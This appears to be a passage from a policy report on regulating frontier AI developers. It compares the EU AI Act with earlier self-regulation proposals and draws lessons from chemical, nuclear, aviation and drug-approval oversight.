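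The AI Office has so few people that it depends on what developers tell it. In a letter to EU leaders that Uuk summarised, campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament warned that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They wanted the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. For example, a developer calculates whether its own model has crossed 10^25 operations, and the Commission may not find out if the calculation is wrong.

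### How much of the non-paper survived

The final rules resemble the French, German and Italian non-paper of November 2023 more in their methods than in their legal force. The three governments wanted codes of conduct to be the main instrument, and a code now contains nearly all the practical detail. They wanted developers to describe their models on model cards, and signatories of the code now fill in a standard documentation form, which they give to officials and business customers but need not publish. The non-paper also proposed a period without sanctions, and developers had one in practice because the duties applied for a year before the Commission could fine anyone.

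The safety chapter also keeps some self-regulation by letting each company set its own limit on acceptable risk. The three governments would probably have accepted that, but the Act also has a separate tier for the strongest models, which they had opposed.

The Act and the non-paper differ mainly in how they treat a company that does not cooperate. A developer could have ignored the non-paper's code repeatedly before the authorities began to design a penalty. Under the Act, a developer that rejects the code is still bound by Article 55, and one that gives a misleading answer to a formal request already risks a fine. Independent experts also led the drafting of the Act's code, whereas under the non-paper developers' own best practices would have determined what a model card contained.

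The Act is therefore co-regulation with legal force rather than self-regulation. But until the Commission rejects a company's risk assessment or orders a change to a model, developers will have little evidence of how much more the Act restricts them than the non-paper would have.

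## Self-regulation and licensing in other industries

Rules for frontier AI are too new to have much of a track record, so both sides in 2023 argued from older industries. In the Senate, Lindsey Graham compared AI developers to the builders of nuclear power plants, and Gary Marcus modelled his proposal on drug approval. Supporters of self-regulation could point to nuclear operators, who inspect one another's plants, and to aircraft manufacturers, whose own engineers do much of the official checking.

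How relevant another industry's example is to AI depends largely on whether the firms are few enough to watch one another, whether one firm's accident damages every firm's reputation, whether outsiders can measure failure, and whether experts agree on a test.

| | Few firms | Shared reputation | Measurable failure | Agreed test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | No, about 1,500 in the main American study | Yes | Yes, plants report their toxic releases | No, companies set their own targets |
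| Nuclear power | Yes, 26 American operators in 2011 | Yes | Yes, for example unplanned shutdowns | Yes, for known designs |
| Airliners | Yes | Partly | Yes, crashes are public | Yes, but weaker for new systems |
| Medicines | No | Partly | Yes, though side effects may take years to appear | Yes, controlled trials |
| Frontier AI | Yes | Partly | Only for some harms | No |

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

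In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Canadian chemical companies launched the Responsible Care programme the next year, and the main American trade association made it a condition of membership in 1989. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) cites industry figures showing that favourable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30% to 14% during the 1980s. Most people did not distinguish one company from another, so accidents at careless firms also hurt careful ones.

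The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no limit on pollution. Each company chose its own targets, and its chief executive signed an annual self-assessment that no outsider had to verify. A company could meet the requirement for "ongoing reduction" of waste by using less paper in its offices. The association had never expelled a member for failing to comply, and one of its directors described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". This was partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors can punish one another, which AI developers have also found.

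King and Lenox could test the programme because American plants must report their releases of toxic chemicals to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). They used reports from 3,606 plants, owned by about 1,500 firms, for 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant's releases with those expected from a plant of its size in the same industry. Then they tested whether members improved faster than non-members.

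King and Lenox found no sign that members improved faster than non-members. In the simpler calculations members improved more slowly, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for lasting differences between firms. That stricter calculation depends on the few firms that joined or left during the period, so it could easily have missed a small effect. Total toxic emissions in the industry fell by nearly half over the same years, so a member could truthfully report a large improvement even if the programme had contributed nothing to it.

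Firms that polluted more than similar firms were more likely to join Responsible Care, so a simple comparison of members and non-members is unfair. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to remove this bias using data on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. A working paper version, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, explains the method with an example. Suppose local officials press Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining Responsible Care then takes Dow less extra effort, so it is more likely to join. If it does, its Louisiana plant also becomes a member's plant, for reasons unrelated to pollution in Louisiana.

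With this method, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with an equivalent plant outside the programme. Plants in the sample were cutting pollution by about 4% a year, so the increase offset nearly four years of typical reductions. The exact figure is uncertain. The working paper, which used a smaller sample, found no average effect in most calculations and a 7–9% increase in air pollution per employee in a few. The method also relies on the doubtful assumption that a company which learns to clean up one plant cannot cheaply do the same at another. But neither version found that the programme reduced pollution on average.

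The same researchers found a much better result for accidents in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013). They studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69.3%. When they matched members' plants with similar plants of non-members, the estimate was only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Even the lower figure implied savings of $180 million a year.

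A likely reason for the difference is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant, while neighbours bear most of the harm from routine pollution. Members therefore had reason to follow good advice on accidents even without penalties. If the same holds for AI, voluntary cooperation should work better against the theft of a company's model weights than against dangers that fall mainly on outsiders.

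Chemical industry representatives told the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002) that they had replaced the programme's old codes and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification. According to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, outside certification became compulsory for all participants in 2005. The findings on pollution therefore apply to the older version of the programme. Andrew King has since concluded, in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* from the Tuck School of Business, that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, and often on outside checks.

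The White House commitments of 2023 closely resembled the original Responsible Care in that both set broad aims but provided for no outside checks or penalties. The accord of 2026 requires an external auditor, so the pollution studies are weaker evidence against it. But AI has nothing like the EPA's public record of toxic releases. King and Lenox warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries, and Wang and colleagues had to score AI companies mainly on documents the companies had chosen to publish.

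### Peer inspection of nuclear power plants

The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979, was the worst accident in American commercial nuclear power. Nine months later the operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their plants. The standard account, Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), draws on well over a hundred interviews. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* explains that Rees's title refers to the belief among the industry's leaders that a disaster at one plant would hurt every operator. Officials told Rees that each company had behaved like an island before the accident.

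The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which investigated the spill of 2010, studied INPO as a possible model for the oil industry. Its 2011 report describes how an inspection worked:

1. INPO assembled a team of about twenty. A third were its own staff, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and a third came from other operators for that inspection only.
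2. The team studied the plant's data for two weeks, spent two weeks on site, and took another week or two to write and review its report.
3. INPO gave the plant a grade from 1, the best, to 5.
4. Once a year INPO's president read out every plant's grade to the 26 chief executives in a private room. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot.
5. The operators' mutual insurance company looked at the grades and charged safer plants less.

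A grade of 5 meant the plant should shut down, though no plant had received one since the late 1980s. The insurer also required operators to belong to INPO or arrange equivalent oversight. INPO could hire good inspectors because it paid industry salaries, which government agencies usually cannot match.

Peer pressure had limits. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including employees asleep on the job. INPO sent letters and scheduled more inspections, but the owner's response did not satisfy it. INPO had no power to close the plant, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, then ordered it to shut down. King and Lenox quote Rees's description of the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". An INPO panel condemned the owner's recovery plan, and several top executives lost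 their jobs in 1988.

In *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), Congress's auditors, the GAO, found no evidence that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) used INPO's evaluations instead of its own inspections. But about twelve times in two years, the NRC had decided not to issue a public safety notice because INPO had already warned the operators. INPO's reports were secret, so the public might not learn of the problem. The GAO recommended that the NRC publish such notices anyway.

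The National Commission credited INPO with helping to cut radiation exposure to a sixth of its level in the 1980s and to reduce emergency shutdowns. INPO's own contribution is hard to isolate, because all the operators joined, leaving no non-members for comparison, and the NRC was also tightening its rules after Three Mile Island. Rees's interviews show how executives came to take INPO seriously, but not how many accidents it prevented. Critics doubt that the NRC was strict enough. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?*, by the watchdog group POGO, concluded that the NRC had for nearly twenty years let serious safety problems go unrepaired.

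The balance between the NRC and INPO may now change. In March 2026 the NRC voted for a leaner inspection system. Together with other recent and proposed changes, the new system cuts routine inspection hours by 38%, according to the NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). The agency justified the cut by the industry's better performance. It also told its staff to assess the combined effect of the changes by December 2028 and then review the agency's agreement with INPO. If safety gets worse, that will suggest INPO depended on the regulator more than its admirers thought.

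### A nuclear-style institute for AI

Many writers on AI find the nuclear example attractive. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear energy the most direct parallel among the industries it compares. Critics object that nuclear weapons involve central control and clear physical limits, so the paper draws only on civilian power stations. This does not fully answer the objection, because AI models, unlike reactors, can be copied and shared online. Chen (2026), in *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, reports that OpenAI's former safety lead also wants developers to face nuclear-style rules, with "layers of redundancy" in each release.

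Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that an "AI Three Mile Island" would damage the whole industry's reputation, so each developer has an interest in the others' safety, but none has enough reason to pay for it alone. He proposes that the law require the leading developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a mutual company they own together. The insurer would then have reason to inspect them all, a job for which the nuclear insurer relies on INPO. He expects no such mutual to form unless the government requires it. Trout works for an AI insurance company, though it did not fund his research.

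The small number of firms suits this plan. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) counts only a handful of frontier developers and notes that they hold most of the expertise, which favours making them work out good practices under close supervision. It is less certain that developers share a reputation. The break-ins of summer 2026 led to new bills in Congress that would bind every large developer, so one company's accident can harm the others. But AI developers compete for the same customers, and one may gain business when a rival has an accident. Electricity companies mostly served separate regions at regulated prices, so an operator lost little by teaching a neighbour how to run a safer plant.

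Competition also makes peer inspection awkward. The National Commission expected oil companies to resist inspectors who might reveal their technology to competitors, and AI developers guard their training methods at least as closely. An independent auditor reduces this problem but may know less than an engineer from a rival company. Reactors change slowly, whereas INPO's inspectors would find a different model in use each time they visited an AI company.

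James Ellis, who led INPO until 2012, gave a talk at Stanford University subtitled "Why Does It Work and Why Can't It Be Replicated?", recorded in CISAC's *Self-Regulatory Lessons From the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* (2015). In his slides, he listed five reasons for INPO's success: committed chief executives, an exclusive focus on safety, industry support, accountability and independence. The accord's board committees are meant to secure the commitment of chief executives, but its signatories have no joint body as independent as INPO, and no American regulator can withdraw their licence. Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues for similar reasons that the accord needs binding enforcement or federal oversight behind it.

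The NRC also stations its own resident inspectors at nuclear plants. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes placing independent examiners inside AI companies, modelled on the supervision of nuclear plants and large banks. The government would first set hazard levels and the safeguards for each. This would address the lack of an agreed test, but the government would have only six months to write the levels, and AI developers have been working on that task since 2023.

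### When firms keep their promises

INPO and Responsible Care differed in so many ways that comparing them cannot show which difference mattered. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examined when a facility's commitment to regulate itself led to better compliance. It used a sample of American industrial facilities under a single law, the Clean Air Act, from 1993 to 2003.

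Facilities were more likely to follow through on their commitments when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and when they had made the commitments without an explicit threat of punishment. Those with a poor record of obeying the law were significantly less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

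These findings partly contradict King and Lenox's view that self-regulation needed explicit sanctions. Ruvinsky writes in *Virtue or Else* that the regulators' "watchful eyes" mattered more than their "shaking fists". A plausible explanation is that facilities that volunteer want to do well, and being watched keeps their managers from neglecting the promise. But facilities that volunteer without a threat may already be more conscientious, so a government would not necessarily improve behaviour by threatening less.

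The result on surveillance is the most useful for AI. It suggests that the lack of a monitor was a more serious fault in the White House commitments than the lack of fines. The result on competitors fits the earlier two-firm example, in which a company loses ground if only it has to behave well. However, inspectors of facilities under the Clean Air Act knew what to measure. An inspector at an AI company could confirm that it had run a test, but would find it harder to judge whether the test was good enough.

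### Delegated certification of aircraft

A new airliner design needs something close to a licence, because no American airline may fly it until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies it. The agency has too few specialists to check every part, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to approve technical work on its behalf, while the manufacturer continues to pay them. In 2011 the National Commission praised this as a good example of government and industry sharing experts. It noted that major accidents had fallen from 14 or 15 a year in the 1950s to four or five by 1991, although airlines operated at least ten times as many flights.

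Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a faulty sensor set off MCAS, software that repeatedly pushed the nose down. During development, Boeing had made MCAS more powerful and allowed it to act on a single sensor's reading.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of aviation regulators, reported in October 2019 that the FAA had not known enough about MCAS to assess it properly. Boeing had scattered the information across different documents and had not clearly explained changes to the system. About 45 FAA staff supervised a Boeing unit of some 1,500 people. The panel also saw signs that Boeing put undue pressure on employees acting for the government.

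The House transport committee examined that conflict of interest in its final report of September 2020. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and he judged the outcome catastrophic. Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew of the result but did not report it to the agency. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of respondents in that role said they had perceived undue pressure. The committee also found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own experts after Boeing objected.

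The official test was inadequate. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, found in September 2019 that Boeing had not simulated the many alarms a crew would face when the sensor failed. Experts agreed on how to certify airliners in general, but they had misjudged how people would respond to a new automatic system.

Congress kept delegation but tightened the rules in December 2020. Under the new law, the FAA must approve the individual employees who act for it, and manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information and may not interfere with those employees. In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA. Airlines' long-term safety record under delegation is very good, so one failed design does not prove that delegation makes flying more dangerous overall. But the Boeing case shows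 that a licence gives limited protection if the regulator learns only what the applicant tells it.

Frontier AI has the same shortage of public experts, and the licensing proposals of 2023 would also have left most testing to developers. The National Commission had described a worse example in finance, where the Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme from 2004. The SEC's chairman ended the programme in 2008, calling it "fundamentally flawed". AI auditors who report to a public authority and whom the developer cannot dismiss would avoid part of Boeing's problem.

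Aviation is also better at learning from failure. A crash is public, and independent investigators can usually recover the flight recorders. The review *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes proposals to copy the incident reporting used in aviation and nuclear power, including reports of near misses. Ortega, whose work it covers, recommends that AI developers decide in advance which events they must report. Deciding this in advance would have helped in summer 2026, but investigators would still need a developer's internal records to reconstruct what a model had done.

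### Drug approval and its price

A drug company has to prove its case before it can sell anything. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) controls each stage:

1. The company tests the drug in laboratories and on animals. It then submits a plan for human trials, which the FDA has 30 days to stop.
2. In phase 1, a few dozen volunteers take the drug so that researchers can study its safety and dose.
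3. In phase 2, up to several hundred patients take it, and researchers look for signs that it works.
4. In phase 3, hundreds or thousands of patients usually receive either the drug or a comparison treatment at random.
5. FDA scientists review the data and approve or refuse the drug, normally within about a year.
6. The company continues to report side effects after approval, and the FDA can withdraw the drug.

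Since 1938, American law has required companies to provide evidence that a new drug is safe before they sell it. Under that law, an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, held back thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe malformations in thousands of children in other countries. Congress responded to the scandal in 1962 with amendments that required companies to prove a drug was effective as well as safe. The amendments also ended the rule that let a drug go on sale if the FDA did not object in time.

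The economist Sam Peltzman estimated the cost of this change in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). More than 40 new chemical entities, drugs with a new active ingredient, reached the American market each year, on average, before the amendments, and about 16 afterwards. He used a statistical model to predict the number of new drugs from the size of the drug market, and attributed the whole shortfall to the law. He then compared the value of the missing drugs with the money that patients no longer wasted on useless ones. He concluded that the net cost to consumers was equivalent to a 5 to 10% tax on their drug purchases, or $250 million to $500 million a year on purchases of about $5 billion.

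Later research supports part of this. A 1978 study by Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the United States with Britain, where companies worked with similar science but under looser rules in the 1960s. New drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during that decade and about threefold in Britain. The law therefore probably reduced innovation, but much of the decline would have happened without it. The number of new drugs had also begun to fall a few years before 1962.

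Peltzman's estimate of the benefits is more doubtful. He relied largely on sales, reasoning that doctors would stop prescribing a drug once they learned it did not work. But doctors may not be able to tell, since many patients recover anyway. After 1962 the FDA had experts review the drugs it had cleared since 1938 on safety alone. By 1984 it had found 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective, almost a third. Many had been on sale for decades without it becoming clear from their sales that they did not work.

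Most of the loss that Peltzman measured came from requiring proof of effectiveness. The FDA had checked safety since 1938, and companies had still introduced many new drugs. Proposals for frontier AI mostly concern safety, so his figures are weak evidence that checking models before release would cause as large a loss. They are better evidence of a kind of loss that regulators can easily overlook, because patients who would have benefited from a drug that nobody developed do not know it, while patients who take a harmful drug can complain.

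In *Safe Before Sale* (2023), Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, favoured FDA-style oversight of foundation models, with the burden of proof on developers and industry fees funding the regulator. Of the four older industries, medicine has the most widely accepted test, and frontier AI differs from it most in how it can be tested. A trial measures a drug's effect on a particular disease, and the approved drug stays the same. People use a general-purpose model for thousands of tasks, and developers update it often. Researchers also cannot run a trial of a rare catastrophe, so they can only test for abilities that might contribute to one.

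Human drug trials usually take several years, longer than most AI models stay on the market, while the American bills of 2026 would give the government only a few weeks to review a model. Evidence on FDA drug reviews suggests that faster review can be worth its risks. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the shorter reviews Congress had funded through industry fees since 1992 saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs that companies later withdrew cost at most 56,000.

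Those fees came with deadlines, and Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in 2012 that drugs the FDA approved just before a deadline had more safety problems afterwards than drugs it approved at other times. A government laboratory with a fixed number of days to examine an AI model would face similar pressure, unless the law let it ask for more time when a test gave a worrying result.
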